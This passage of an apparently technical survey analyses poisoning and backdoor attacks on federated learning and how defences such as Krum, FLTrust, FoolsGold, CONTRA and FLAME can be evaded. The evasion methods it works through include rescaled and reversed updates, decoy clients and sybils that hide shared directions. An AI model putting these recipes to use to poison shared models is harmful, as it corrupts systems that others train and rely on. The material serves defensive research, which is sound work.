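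The enlarged updates' closeness to each other also can't explain the CIFAR-10 result on its own if they were extremely far from the honest updates. With ten updates and f = 3, the largest value Krum allows, each score covers five neighbours, so a very distant group would need six members for Krum to select one of them. But trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each coordinate before averaging, limited the same attack to 0.8%. This suggests that malicious updates were not in the majority. It seems more likely that they were only moderately far from the honest updates, or that Krum counted fewer neighbours than its theory requires.

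The results for IBA should be interpreted differently because its triggers exploit weaknesses the model already has. On CIFAR-10, the triggers succeeded up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had poisoned the model, and no comparison of updates could have prevented those successes.

Dao and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum, which averages the updates with the lowest scores, and gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. In the fixed-trigger attack on CIFAR-10, 83% of the updates it dropped were malicious, but on handwriting 26% were. Krum also loses accuracy when nobody attacks, because it uses only one client's update per round. On handwriting, it reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for averaging.

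An attacker facing Krum has little reason to enlarge its update by n, because Krum applies the update it chooses without averaging it with the others. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one malicious client among ten enlarged its update by a factor of only 2 and trained it to resemble honest updates. Krum chose it in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model learned the attacker's target while still performing well on ordinary data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also report that Krum made their attack stronger.

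### Shrinking an update to bring it closer

Let a be a malicious update, b an honest one and θ the angle between them. If the attacker multiplies a by s, the squared distance to b is

||sa − b||² = s²||a||² − 2s||a|| ||b|| cos θ + ||b||²

If θ is less than 90°, this is smallest at

s = ||b|| cos θ / ||a||

and the remaining distance is ||b|| sin θ. Geometrically, the attacker moves its update along a fixed line to the point nearest b. If b has length 1, a has length 10 and the angle is 60°, the distance is initially 9.5. The best scale shortens a to length 0.5 and reduces the distance to 0.87. The cosine distance is 0.5 both before and after.

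If θ is 90° or more, no positive scale minimizes the distance, which keeps falling toward ||b|| as s approaches zero. So even an update that points directly against b can be shrunk until its distance from b is barely more than ||b||.

An attacker can take an update in any direction and shrink it nearly to zero, which puts it at a distance of about r from every honest update of length r. If each pair of honest updates has cosine ρ, they are r√(2(1 − ρ)) apart. This distance is greater than r when ρ is below 1/2, which means an angle of more than 60°. In that case, an attacker who shrinks the update enough can place it closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to one another.

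### Reversing the honest mean

An update of nearly zero length does little, so the attacker wants one that is short enough to look central and long enough to do harm. A natural choice is −εm, where m is the mean of the honest updates and ε is a positive number. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) calls such attacks inner product manipulation. The attacker tries to give the server's step a negative inner product with the correct step, so that the model's error rises.

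The following derivation assumes that all honest updates have length r, that every pair has the same positive cosine ρ, and that there are many honest clients. Under these assumptions, the squared length of m is about ρr², and so is the inner product of m with each honest update u_i. The squared distance from the reversed update to an honest one is therefore

||u_i + εm||² = r² + 2ερr² + ε²ρr² = r²(1 + ρ((1 + ε)² − 1))

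Two honest updates have a squared distance of 2r²(1 − ρ). The reversed update is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to one another when

ρ < 1/(1 + (1 + ε)²)

For ε = 0.5, the limit on ρ is about 0.31. If ρ = 0.1, the malicious update −εm lies 1.06r from each honest update, while honest updates are 1.34r apart, so the malicious update is the most central by Euclidean distance. By cosine distance, it is an outlier. Its cosine with an honest update is −√ρ, or −0.32, which gives a distance of 1.32, compared with 0.90 between honest updates.

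Krum can do worse than plain averaging. Take nine honest clients and one attacker, again with ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The mean of nine updates is slightly longer than the formula for many clients gives, so the squared distance from the reversed update to each honest one is 1.25r². The reversed update's score over seven neighbours is therefore 8.75r². An honest update has the reversed one as its nearest neighbour, followed by six honest updates at squared distance 1.8r², so its score is 12.05r². Krum chooses the reversed update and moves the model by −0.5m. Averaging would have moved it by (9 − 0.5)/10 = 0.85 times m, in the right direction.

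Colluding attackers can use longer reversed updates, because identical copies add nothing to one another's scores. With 11 attackers among 25 clients, each score covers 12 neighbours, and ten of a malicious update's neighbours are copies of it. The table gives the pairwise cosine below which Krum chooses a reversed update. The assumptions about honest updates are the same, but the last column uses the exact mean of the 14 honest clients.

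| ε | One attacker, many clients | 11 attackers among 25 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.02 |

Xie and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. They trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, and tried all four values of ε. Krum failed when ε was small and still failed at ε = 1, but withstood the attack when ε was large enough. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against an opposite vector, but one scaled to a large length, which Krum rejects.

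Xie and colleagues also give a one-coordinate example. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers each send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then chooses the update with the lowest score. Each malicious update scores only 0.0244 because two of its neighbours are identical copies at distance zero. The best honest update, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum chooses −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

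The proof assumes that honest updates agree fairly well, with none farther from the honest mean than the mean's own length. Under the derivation's assumptions, this means ρ is at least 1/2. Krum then chooses the reversed update if n = 2f + 3, ε is small enough compared with the gaps between honest updates, and there are enough clients. For ε = 1, the proof requires more than 20 honest clients, but the attack worked with 14 in the experiment.

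### When the reversed update works

Ferenczi and colleagues tested reversed updates with ε = 1, and the result depended on the set-up. With 12 honest and three malicious clients, Multi-Krum rejected every enlarged update on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but accepted every reversed one for 30 rounds. With 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, it rejected every update of both kinds in a five-round test. The number of clients doesn't explain the difference, since the derivation gives a limit on ρ of 0.24 in the smaller test and 0.29 in the larger one. The honest updates presumably agreed more closely in the larger test.

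In the smaller test, Ferenczi and colleagues' own method, which used cosine distance, rejected only about 28% of the reversed updates. This may be because their formula, as printed, minimises the total distance between accepted and rejected clients rather than the total distance among accepted ones. Rejecting three identical updates that are far from all the others makes that total large, so the formula can favour accepting them even though cosine distance sets them apart.

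Reversed updates are most dangerous when honest clients disagree, which can happen when their data are non-IID, their batches are small, or training is in its late stages. As the model converges, the gradient the clients share approaches zero, while the random differences between their updates remain. Xie and colleagues point out that Blanchard and colleagues' condition for Krum must therefore eventually fail.

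In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a failure of this kind in a test where 20% of clients trained on deliberately mislabelled images. Multi-Krum stopped protecting the model effectively after about 20 rounds, and the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average over the next 30. They attribute this to all updates getting shorter. However, multiplying every update by the same number changes none of Krum's rankings, so shrinking alone can't be the cause. More likely, the common part of the updates shrinks faster than the differences, which lowers ρ. Their own model of late training treats honest updates as random noise with an average of zero, which amounts to ρ = 0.

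Cosine distance also becomes less effective as ρ falls. In the derivation, the cosine distance between a reversed update and an honest one is √ρ + ρ larger than the distance between two honest updates. This difference is 0.42 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.11 for ρ = 0.01.

### Decoys that distort the scale

An attacker who controls several clients can use one as a decoy. The server will reject the decoy's update, but its presence changes how the other updates look.

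Some defences divide all Euclidean distances by the largest one, so that they can apply a fixed threshold or combine them with cosine distance. Suppose honest updates are 1 apart and a moderate outlier is 5 away from them. Dividing by 5 gives honest distances of 0.2 and outlier distances of 1. If a decoy lies 500 away, the honest distances become 0.002 and the outlier's 0.01, so a threshold of 0.5 that would have caught the outlier now lets it pass. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of distances, so rules like Krum that use only the ranking of scores don't have this weakness.

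Ferenczi and colleagues use this kind of division in their methods for 100 clients, which weight the scaled Euclidean distance and the cosine distance equally. If a decoy shrinks all the other scaled Euclidean distances to almost nothing, the result depends almost entirely on the cosine distance.

Ferenczi and colleagues also use Krum scores to decide whether a round contains obvious outliers. They subtract the highest score among accepted updates from the lowest among rejected ones, then divide by the standard deviation of all scores. A distant decoy greatly increases the standard deviation. If the server also rejects other updates, the decoy doesn't change the difference, so the result falls towards zero and the round appears to have no obvious outliers. They acknowledge that a mixture of obvious and subtle attacks could mislead this step, and they tested each attack only on its own.

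Grouping clients has a similar weakness. Auror, an early defence against poisoned data, used K-means clustering with two groups. K-means divides points into a fixed number of groups to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their group's average. The server can then treat the smaller group as suspicious.

Suppose seven honest clients send 1 and three attackers send 5. K-means with two groups separates them. If one attacker instead sends 100 as a decoy, the total squared distance to the group means is about 25 when the decoy has its own group, and about 6,017 when it is grouped with the other attackers. K-means therefore gives the decoy its own group and puts the two attackers at 5 with the honest clients. In this example, any decoy above about 11.1 has the same effect.

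With three or four groups, the attacker just needs more decoys. Nguyen and colleagues make a related argument against any fixed number of groups. An attacker who plants at least as many different backdoors as there are groups can probably get one of them grouped with honest updates. Their defence, FLAME, lets the clustering method determine the number of groups.

Attackers can also build decoys that differ in direction, so cosine distance doesn't remove the problem, but it limits their effect because it can't exceed 2. Suppose the server normalises the updates before applying K-means, the seven honest updates point the same way, and the decoy points the opposite way. If the other two attackers are 40° from the honest direction, K-means again isolates the decoy and groups the other two with the honest clients. At 90°, it groups them with the decoy. The grouping changes at about 66°. With raw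 Euclidean distance, a long enough decoy can cause K-means to group an outlier at any distance with the honest clients.

### Training under a distance limit

Rescaling changes only an update's length. Attackers can also change how they train, so that the update stays within the distance a server accepts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues do this with a method called constrain-and-scale, which minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

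L = αL_class + (1 − α)L_ano

L_class measures errors on both ordinary and backdoored examples. L_ano measures how unusual the model would look to the server, for example by its Euclidean distance from G. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value sacrifices more of the backdoor's accuracy to make the model look normal. The L_ano penalty discourages distance from G but doesn't cap it. After training, the attacker scales up the update as in model replacement.

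A simpler method, train-and-scale, works if the server checks only lengths or Euclidean distances from G. The attacker trains without a penalty and then multiplies the update by γ = S/||X − G||, where S is the greatest length the server accepts, which gives it a length of exactly S. If the update was longer than S, γ is less than 1 and the update shrinks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that train-and-scale works better than constrain-and-scale against simple detectors, because unrestricted training strengthens the parameters that matter most for the backdoor. Constrain-and-scale works better against more sophisticated detectors. Its models evaded even a detector that measured the cosine similarity between each client's model and G.

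The more honest clients disagree, the larger the malicious part an attacker can hide in an update. Under the assumptions used for the reversed update, every honest update consists of the mean m, with length √ρ r, and an individual part at right angles to it, with length r√(1 − ρ). An attacker who can estimate m could keep it and replace the individual part with a malicious one of the same length, in a direction unrelated to the honest updates. The result has length r and is r√(2(1 − ρ)) from every honest update, just like an honest one. For ρ = 0.1, the malicious part has length 0.95r, three times that of the honest mean.

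This update has cosine ρ with each honest update, the same as two honest updates have with each other, so it also passes a check on cosine distance. Unlike the reversed update, it keeps the honest mean and hides the attack in the part that already differs between honest clients.

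## How defences use the angle between updates

The easiest way for an attacker to adjust an update is to scale it, but multiplying an update by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so scaling doesn't affect the comparison when a server compares only angles. The attacker can still choose the direction, and defences differ in which directions they treat as suspicious. Some reject updates that point away from the majority, others reject updates that point away from one the server computed itself, and a few penalise clients whose updates point in directions that are too similar.

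### What rescaling cannot change

A positive factor γ cancels in the cosine formula, so cos(γu, v) = cos(u, v) for any non-zero vectors u and v. If a client's score depends only on the cosine distances between its update and vectors the client can't influence, multiplying the update by 0.01 or 1,000 doesn't change the score. Nguyen and colleagues give this as their reason for using cosine distance in FLAME, but FLAME compares whole models, and enlarging an update does change the angle between models. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) add in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that the length of an honest update depends on local settings such as the learning rate, which the server doesn't control, so an unusual length is weak evidence of an attack.

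The identity does not describe how an accepted update affects the model. Rescaling an update does not make a harmful direction any less harmful, and an update that passes an angle check can still dominate the average. Suppose nine honest clients send (1, 0) and an attacker sends 1,000 times (0.96, 0.28), which is at cosine distance 0.04 from the others. A server that accepts distances up to 0.05 accepts the attacker's update, and the average becomes (96.9, 28). The model then moves about 100 times as far as it should, so the server also has to limit the length of updates.

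### References that the attacker can move

The identity also requires v to stay fixed when the attacker changes γ. This fails if v is the average of all updates, because a long update pulls the average towards itself.

Take nine honest clients that send (1, 0) and an attacker that sends (0, γ). The average points along (9, γ), which gives these cosines:

| γ | Honest update and average | Malicious update and average |
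|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.996 |

At γ = 100, the attacker appears to agree with the average and the honest clients look like outliers. A rule that drops only low scores, like the one Lesaignoux and colleagues use, would then remove the honest clients and keep the attacker.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) describes a rule, AFA, that accounts for this problem. The server computes each client's cosine similarity to the average, then compares the mean of these similarities with their median. If the mean is lower, the server looks for outliers among the low similarities, and otherwise among the high ones. In the example with γ = 100, the median is 0.09 and the mean is 0.18, so the server looks among the high similarities and finds the attacker. But at γ = 9 all ten similarities are equal, so there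 is no outlier, although the average has turned by 45°. An attacker who can estimate the length of the honest sum can aim for this value of γ.

Comparing clients in pairs avoids the problem when one of the pair is honest, since the attacker can't change an honest client's update. Comparing each client with an update that the server trusts also avoids it.

### Distrusting updates far from the majority

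Clustering by cosine distance began as a way to serve clients with conflicting data. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) uses the cosine similarity of clients' updates to separate clients that a single model can't satisfy. Different data don't necessarily conflict. In one MNIST experiment, one client had the digits 0 to 4 and another 5 to 9, and both updates shrank as the shared model converged. When the two clients' data did conflict, the average update also went to zero, but the longest client update stopped shrinking and even grew. Two non-zero updates that average to zero must point in opposite directions, so the cosine distance between them is 2. The clustering criteria are therefore a short average update and at least one long client update.

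A client that trains on deliberately mislabelled data creates the same kind of conflict. The clustering defence that Li and colleagues tested treats the smaller side of the conflict as malicious. The server starts with each update in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average cosine distance between their members. When two groups remain, it averages the larger and discards the smaller. Because the grouping ignores length, an enlarged update in the larger group keeps its full length in the average. Li and colleagues therefore added automatic clipping, and the resulting defence, ClippedClustering, did best in most of their attack scenarios with IID data.

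A rule that always forms two groups discards clients even when nobody is attacking. FLAME's filter doesn't fix the number of groups. It uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense regions of points and labels the points outside them as outliers. HDBSCAN links the closest updates first and forms larger groups as the permitted distance increases. Among the groups that are large enough, it keeps those that score best for stability and even density.

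FLAME sets the minimum group size to n/2 + 1, a majority of the n clients, so at most one group can form and every update outside it is an outlier. Suppose ten updates lie in a plane, six of them at 0°, 2°, 4°, 6°, 8° and 10°, and the other four at 60°, 61°, 62° and 120°. The first six form a group once the permitted gap reaches 2°, and no other update joins them until the gap reaches 50°. FLAME would keep these six and reject the other four, even though the three updates near 60° are closer together, because three updates are too few to form a group.

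This helps when attackers plant several backdoors at once. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of the 100 clients malicious and divided among up to eight backdoors. No backdoor succeeded, and every update that the filter accepted was honest. But the filter depends on an honest majority. When exactly half the clients were malicious, FLAME accepted all the updates. With 100 clients, a group needs at least 51 members, so if only 50 clients are honest, every group must include an attacker.

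According to *MUDGUARD* (2022), another difficulty is that honest updates also point in different directions once the model converges. To handle this, the server lists each client's similarities to all clients, using a version of cosine similarity that first subtracts a mean, and then clusters the lists by Euclidean distance.

A simplified case with ordinary cosine similarity shows why this can help. Suppose all honest updates are at right angles to one another and to the malicious ones, and f malicious clients send identical updates. An honest client's list contains a 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, so two honest lists are √2 apart. A malicious client's list contains f ones, so it is √(f + 1) from an honest list. With 11 malicious clients this distance is about 3.5, so the honest clients form a recognisable group even though their updates are at right angles to one another.

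### Distrusting updates far from a trusted one

A server with some clean data doesn't need to assume that most clients are honest. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) has the server collect a small root dataset, often about 100 examples, and train on it each round as a client would. For a keyboard model, employees could type the examples, and for digit recognition, workers could label them by hand.

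Let u_0 be the server's own update. Each client's weight is its cosine similarity to u_0, with negative values set to zero:

t_i = max(0, cos(u_i, u_0))

The server rescales every client's update to the length of u_0 and takes the weighted average:

Δ = Σ t_i (||u_0|| / ||u_i||) u_i / Σ t_i

Setting negative cosines to zero matters because a negative weight would reverse the update and still include it in the average.

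For example, suppose u_0 = (1, 0), two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and two malicious clients send (−30, 40) and (30, 40). Plain averaging gives (0.35, 19.95). Under FLTrust, the cosines are 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6, so the third update gets no weight. FLTrust scales the fourth down to (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a weight of 0.6. The result, (0.68, 0.24), points mostly along u_0, although the remaining malicious update turns it to one side.

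Taking the inner product of Δ with u_0 explains why the rule doesn't need an honest majority:

Δ · u_0 = ||u_0||² Σ t_i² / Σ t_i

The inner product of Δ and u_0 is positive whenever at least one client has a positive weight. However many clients are malicious, they can't make the server move against its own update or make Δ longer than u_0. But they can still turn Δ to one side of u_0. If honest clients have a cosine of 0.1 with u_0 and an attacker has 0.7, the attacker gets seven times the weight of each honest client.

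Cao and colleagues tested the rule against attackers who knew everything about the training process and optimised their updates against it. On a version of MNIST, the model's error rate was 4% with 60% of clients malicious, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. An attack designed for Krum raised the error rate of a model trained with Krum from 10% to 90%.

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the learned model and the best one that holds for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and that the root data and all clients' data come from the same distribution. The bound is loose for large models because its error term grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. For the digit network, with 199,210 parameters and 100 root examples, one factor in this term is about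 84 times the constant that describes how much gradients vary between examples.

FLTrust's main weakness is its root data. Cao and colleagues found that the method works as long as these data don't differ too much from the clients' data overall. Awan, Luo and Li object in *CONTRA* that an honest client whose data differ from the root dataset may lose influence. In the kangaroo example, the one client with kangaroo photographs may get a low weight if the server's clean photographs contain no kangaroos.

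*FLTG* (Wen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this bias. The server also begins by discarding clients whose updates have a cosine of zero or less with its own. From the remaining clients, it chooses as a reference the one whose update is at the largest angle from the previous round's global model. Clients similar to this reference get less weight, and the server then rescales and averages the updates as in FLTrust. Wen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against established attacks, including label flipping and the attack on Krum. They report that it outperformed earlier defences when clients' data were extremely uneven, and that it still worked when more than half of the clients were malicious.

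An attacker who knows this rule may be able to exploit the choice of reference. Suppose the server's update and the previous global direction are both at 0°, and honest updates lie between −40° and 40°. The attacker sends one update at 85° and several at −80°. All of these updates have a positive cosine with the server's update, so they pass the first check. The update at 85° becomes the reference, and those at −80° get the most weight because they are the least similar to the reference.

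Wen and colleagues also argue that Euclidean methods need to know the number of malicious clients and require more computation. Krum does need that number, but because of how it chooses neighbours, which has little to do with Euclidean distance. Cosine and Euclidean distance take nearly the same amount of computation, and FLTrust requires less than Krum because it compares updates with a single reference.

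### Distrusting updates that are too similar

An attacker may register many fake clients, called sybils, and use them to outvote the honest ones. Fung and colleagues demonstrated this with ten honest clients that each held images of a single digit. They added sybils that held images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. One sybil caused the model to label 35.9% of 1s as 7, and two sybils raised this to 96.2%, because only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s.

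The FoolsGold defence assumes that honest clients send varied updates because their data differ, while sybils share an aim and so keep pushing the model in the same direction. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds, finds the highest cosine similarity between that client's total and any other client's, and reduces the learning rate of clients with a close match. FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority or an estimate of the number of sybils, but at least one honest client must have data for each class, since otherwise the model couldn't learn that class.

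Adding up updates makes a persistent common direction easier to see. Suppose the updates of two clients have cosine ρ in each round because they share a part that stays the same, while the rest is random and changes every time. After T rounds, the cosine between their totals is

Tρ / (Tρ + 1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the cosine is 0.69 after 20 rounds and 0.92 after 100. The same calculation applies to honest clients with similar data, so they can look like sybils over time.

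FoolsGold has a step called pardoning for honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. For example, an honest client's highest similarity might be 0.4, with a sybil whose own highest similarity is 0.95. The server then multiplies the 0.4 by 0.4/0.95, which lowers it to 0.17. The similarity between the sybils stays at 0.95.

CONTRA, by Awan and colleagues, uses the same basic idea but averages each client's k highest similarities, where k depends on an estimate of how many clients are malicious. The client's initial learning rate is 1 − τ, where τ is this average. A client with a high τ also loses reputation, which makes the server less likely to pick it in later rounds. On average across their label-flipping tests on three datasets, CONTRA reached 80.8% accuracy and let 0.9% of attacks succeed, compared with 76.3% and 3.2% for FoolsGold.

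CONTRA detects attackers by the similarity of their updates, so it is less effective against a single attacker. When Awan and colleagues reduced the number of malicious clients from 20 to one, the attack's success rate against CONTRA rose from 1.9% to 8.43%, and accuracy fell from 85.22% to 81.23%. Combining CONTRA with Multi-Krum, which detects outliers, reduced the success rate to 2.7% and raised accuracy to 84.88%.

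Fung and colleagues argue that sybils can't change direction without weakening their attack, which is true of one update on its own but not of two coordinated updates. If two sybils both want to send a, one can send a + p and the other a − p, where p is at right angles to a, and the sum is still 2a. When p is as long as a, the two updates are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, and each is only 1.41 times as long as a. Awan and colleagues acknowledge that this tactic could defeat CONTRA. Fung and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the parameters that matter for the model's output, since the attacker would prefer to hide p in the others.

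CosDefense, another filter, computes the cosine between the last layer of each client's update and the last layer of the global model G, and flags clients whose cosine is far above the rest. The attacker can't change G's last layer within a round, so rescaling an update doesn't help it avoid detection. But a rule that flags only high cosines would accept an update whose last layer points exactly opposite to G's, because its cosine is −1.

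### How the same similarity can count for or against a client

FLAME treats two nearly parallel updates as support for each other, while FoolsGold treats them as possible evidence that one attacker controls both clients. The right interpretation depends on how similar honest updates are to each other. Let h be the typical cosine between two honest updates, s the cosine between two malicious updates, and x the cosine between an honest and a malicious update.

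Majority clustering requires an honest majority whose updates are more similar to one another than to the attackers' updates. FoolsGold and CONTRA require the attackers' updates to be more similar to one another than honest clients' updates are. Both approaches can work if similarity is highest among attackers and lowest between attackers and honest clients.

With IID data, the cosine similarity between honest clients' updates, h, may be 0.9. If the attackers vary their updates so that the similarity between them, s, is only 0.5, CONTRA's formula gives attackers an initial learning rate of 0.5 and honest clients only 0.1. FLAME would instead keep the honest majority.

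With strongly non-IID data, the cosine similarities between two honest updates (h) and between an honest and a malicious update (x) may both be close to 0, while the similarity between two malicious updates (s) is 0.95. CONTRA then gives honest clients a learning rate of about 1 and attackers 0.05. FLAME is likely to do worse. If three of ten clients are malicious, its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups those three almost immediately, but the honest clients don't join any group until the permitted cosine distance is about 1. The first group to reach six members is therefore likely to include all three attackers.

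In ordinary federated training, h seems to be low. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) averaged the cosine similarity over every pair of updates from 50 clients. When clients trained for several steps before replying, the average fell close to zero within a few rounds on every task. When each client sent a single gradient instead, the average was higher, though on the handwriting task it approached the same level after about 1,500 rounds.

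A low h makes FoolsGold's assumption more plausible, but it doesn't rule out majority clustering. For the digit network, a consistent similarity of 0.05 between honest clients is still far above chance, and clustering can use it to separate them from attackers if x is lower.

Awan and colleagues' tests of CONTRA show how penalising similarity can hurt honest clients. A third of their 100 clients were malicious, and the data were close to IID. When clients made one pass over their data in each round, the model reached 83.2% accuracy on MNIST with ten clients per round, but only 78.5% with 40. Awan and colleagues attribute the drop to CONTRA penalising more honest clients. The drop disappeared when clients made five passes, with 86.7% accuracy for ten clients and 87.9% for 40. This fits the finding that honest updates become less alike with longer local training, although the extra training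 also improves accuracy directly.

Their results for FoolsGold are harder to interpret. They say it wrongly penalises honest clients when data are IID, but on MNIST its accuracy was lowest when the data were most uneven. Uneven data can lower accuracy even without a defence, so the accuracy results don't show how much of the loss FoolsGold caused. FoolsGold did let more attacks succeed with nearly IID data than with moderately uneven data (4.3% versus 1.6% when 20% of clients were malicious).

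### FLAME's comparison with other defences

Nguyen and colleagues compared FLAME with earlier defences under the constrain-and-scale attack, in which the attacker trains a backdoored model to look normal and then enlarges its update. They tested the defences on word prediction on Reddit posts, image recognition on CIFAR-10 and detection of malicious traffic from household devices. The table gives the percentage of backdoored inputs on which the attack succeeded, and the last column gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

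| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 81.9 | 100.0 | 89.8 |
| Krum | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 |
| FoolsGold | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.3 |
| AFA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| FLAME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.9 |

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Krum and FoolsGold did worse on CIFAR-10 than no defence. They removed many honest updates, which increased the malicious share of those that remained. These results are several years old, and Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the competing defences themselves.

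On Reddit, where users write about different things, every client that FoolsGold rejected was malicious, and every client that AFA rejected was honest. On CIFAR-10, the reverse was true. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the data, which they describe as highly non-IID on Reddit and highly IID on CIFAR-10. That fits the two rules' assumptions, since FoolsGold penalises similar updates and AFA penalises deviating ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues call their image data non-IID elsewhere in the paper, and both rules failed on device traffic, so the data distribution may not be the whole explanation.

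On CIFAR-10, about 14% of the updates that FLAME's angle filter accepted were malicious, and about three-quarters of those it rejected were honest. AFA separated the two groups perfectly in the same test. FLAME still scored 0% because it then clipped the accepted updates and added random noise to the model, which removed what was left of the backdoor. On Reddit and device traffic, FLAME's filter accepted only honest updates, but on Reddit 78% of the updates it rejected were also honest.

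In a separate test on device traffic, with 40 malicious clients among 100, noise alone removed the backdoor only when its standard deviation reached 0.10, and ordinary accuracy fell to 54.2%. With filtering first, a tenth of that noise was enough to remove the backdoor, and accuracy was 80.5%. Adding clipping raised accuracy to 100%.

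## Why the length of an update must also be bounded

An update that passes an angular filter still enters the average at full length, so defences that compare angles usually limit length in a separate step.

### One long update among ten

Suppose nine honest clients send updates of length 1 at angles of −8°, −6° and so on up to 8°, and an attacker sends an update of length 100 at 10°. Each update is 2° from its nearest neighbour, a cosine distance of 0.0006. No two are more than 18° apart, a cosine distance of 0.049, so none has an outlying direction for a filter to reject.

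The honest updates average (0.996, 0). Including the attacker's update changes the average to (10.74, 1.74), which is 10.9 times as long and points 9.2° away from the honest direction. The attacker's update is one of ten but makes up 92% of their total length. If it had the same direction but a length of 1, it would turn the average by only 1°.

An update that points in exactly the right direction can still do harm if it is so long that the model overshoots the minimum. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl and the honest average covers 20% of the distance to the minimum. A step 10.9 times as long covers 218% of that distance, so the model lands on the other side of the minimum, 1.18 times as far away as it was before the step. After 20 such rounds, it is about 27 times as far away as it was at the start. Li and colleagues describe this overshooting as an obvious drawback of clustering by cosine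 similarity.

The problem is worse for rules that apply a single update. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) use cosine distance in Krum and similar rules. With Krum, an update 100 times too long moves the model 100 times too far. They say the danger is greatest with EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network, where long updates to the layers that rescale internal signals can make the model useless. However, they always combine cosine distance with clipping, so their results don't show how much damage cosine distance would do without it.

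### Clipping, normalisation, rejection and centred clipping

Clipping shortens every update longer than a bound τ and leaves the rest unchanged:

u_i ← u_i · min(1, τ/||u_i||)

Clipping doesn't change the angles between updates, so the server can clip before or after it compares directions. FLAME filters first, while Li and colleagues' ClippedClustering clips first. FLAME sets the bound τ to the median length of the current round's updates, and ClippedClustering uses the median of all lengths recorded so far in training.

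Normalisation gives every update the same length, which in FLTrust is that of the server's own update u_0:

u_i ← (||u_0|| / ||u_i||) u_i

A server can also reject updates of unusual length, keeping u_i only if a ≤ ||u_i|| ≤ b for some limits a and b. *FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a defence called SignGuard rejects updates that are too long or too short. It also says that FLTrust clips long updates, but FLTrust's formula lengthens short ones too.

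Centred clipping limits each update's Euclidean distance from a central vector v, which starts as the previous round's combined update:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (u_i − v) · min(1, τ/||u_i − v||)

In centred clipping, if an update is more than τ away from v, the server moves it to the nearest point at distance τ from v. The server then averages all the updates to get a new v, and repeats. Ordinary clipping does the same with v = 0 and a single pass. Centred clipping can also limit the effect of an update that has a normal length but points the wrong way, because such an update may be far from v.

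The table shows what each method does to three updates that point in the same direction. In this example, the median length, the trusted length and the length of v are all 1, the rejection limits are 0.1 and 10, and centred clipping makes one pass with τ = 0.5.

| Method | Length 100 | Length 1 | Length 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection | removed | 1 | removed |
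| Centred clipping | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the ten-client example, clipping or normalising to length 1 reduces the attacker's effect on the direction of the average from 9.2° to 1.0°. Centred clipping with v = (1, 0) and τ = 0.5 reduces it to about 0.5°. Clipping leaves the malicious direction in the average but limits the combined contribution of f malicious clients to a vector of length at most fτ/n.

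### What happens to very short updates

Clipping leaves a short update unchanged, so the update has little effect on the average. Normalisation lengthens it, which can amplify noise. If the model already fits a client's data well, the client's update may be short and consist mostly of random noise. Lengthening it 100 times gives this noise as much influence as an update from a client whose data could still improve the model.

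FLTrust largely avoids this problem by weighting each update by its cosine with u_0, which is close to zero for an update in a random direction. A plain average of normalised updates gives such an update the same weight as any other.

The target length also matters, because honest updates tend to shrink as the model converges, and normalising them to a fixed length would keep pushing the model past the minimum. FLTrust's target is the length of the server's own update, u_0, so it can shrink too, but it depends on the trusted data. Wen and colleagues tested FLTrust with trusted data of increasing bias, on a scale from 0.1 to 1. Without an attack, accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a bias of 0.8, then fell to 35% at 1. Under an attack adapted to the defence, accuracy had already fallen to 10% at a bias of 0.6. Biased data can distort both the length and the direction of u_0, and these tests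 don't separate the two effects.

Rejecting short updates seems unnecessary before plain averaging, because they have little effect on the average. It makes more sense before Krum, which may select a short reversed update over the honest ones. The drawback is that the server also rejects honest clients whose updates are short.

### Why an honest majority protects the median

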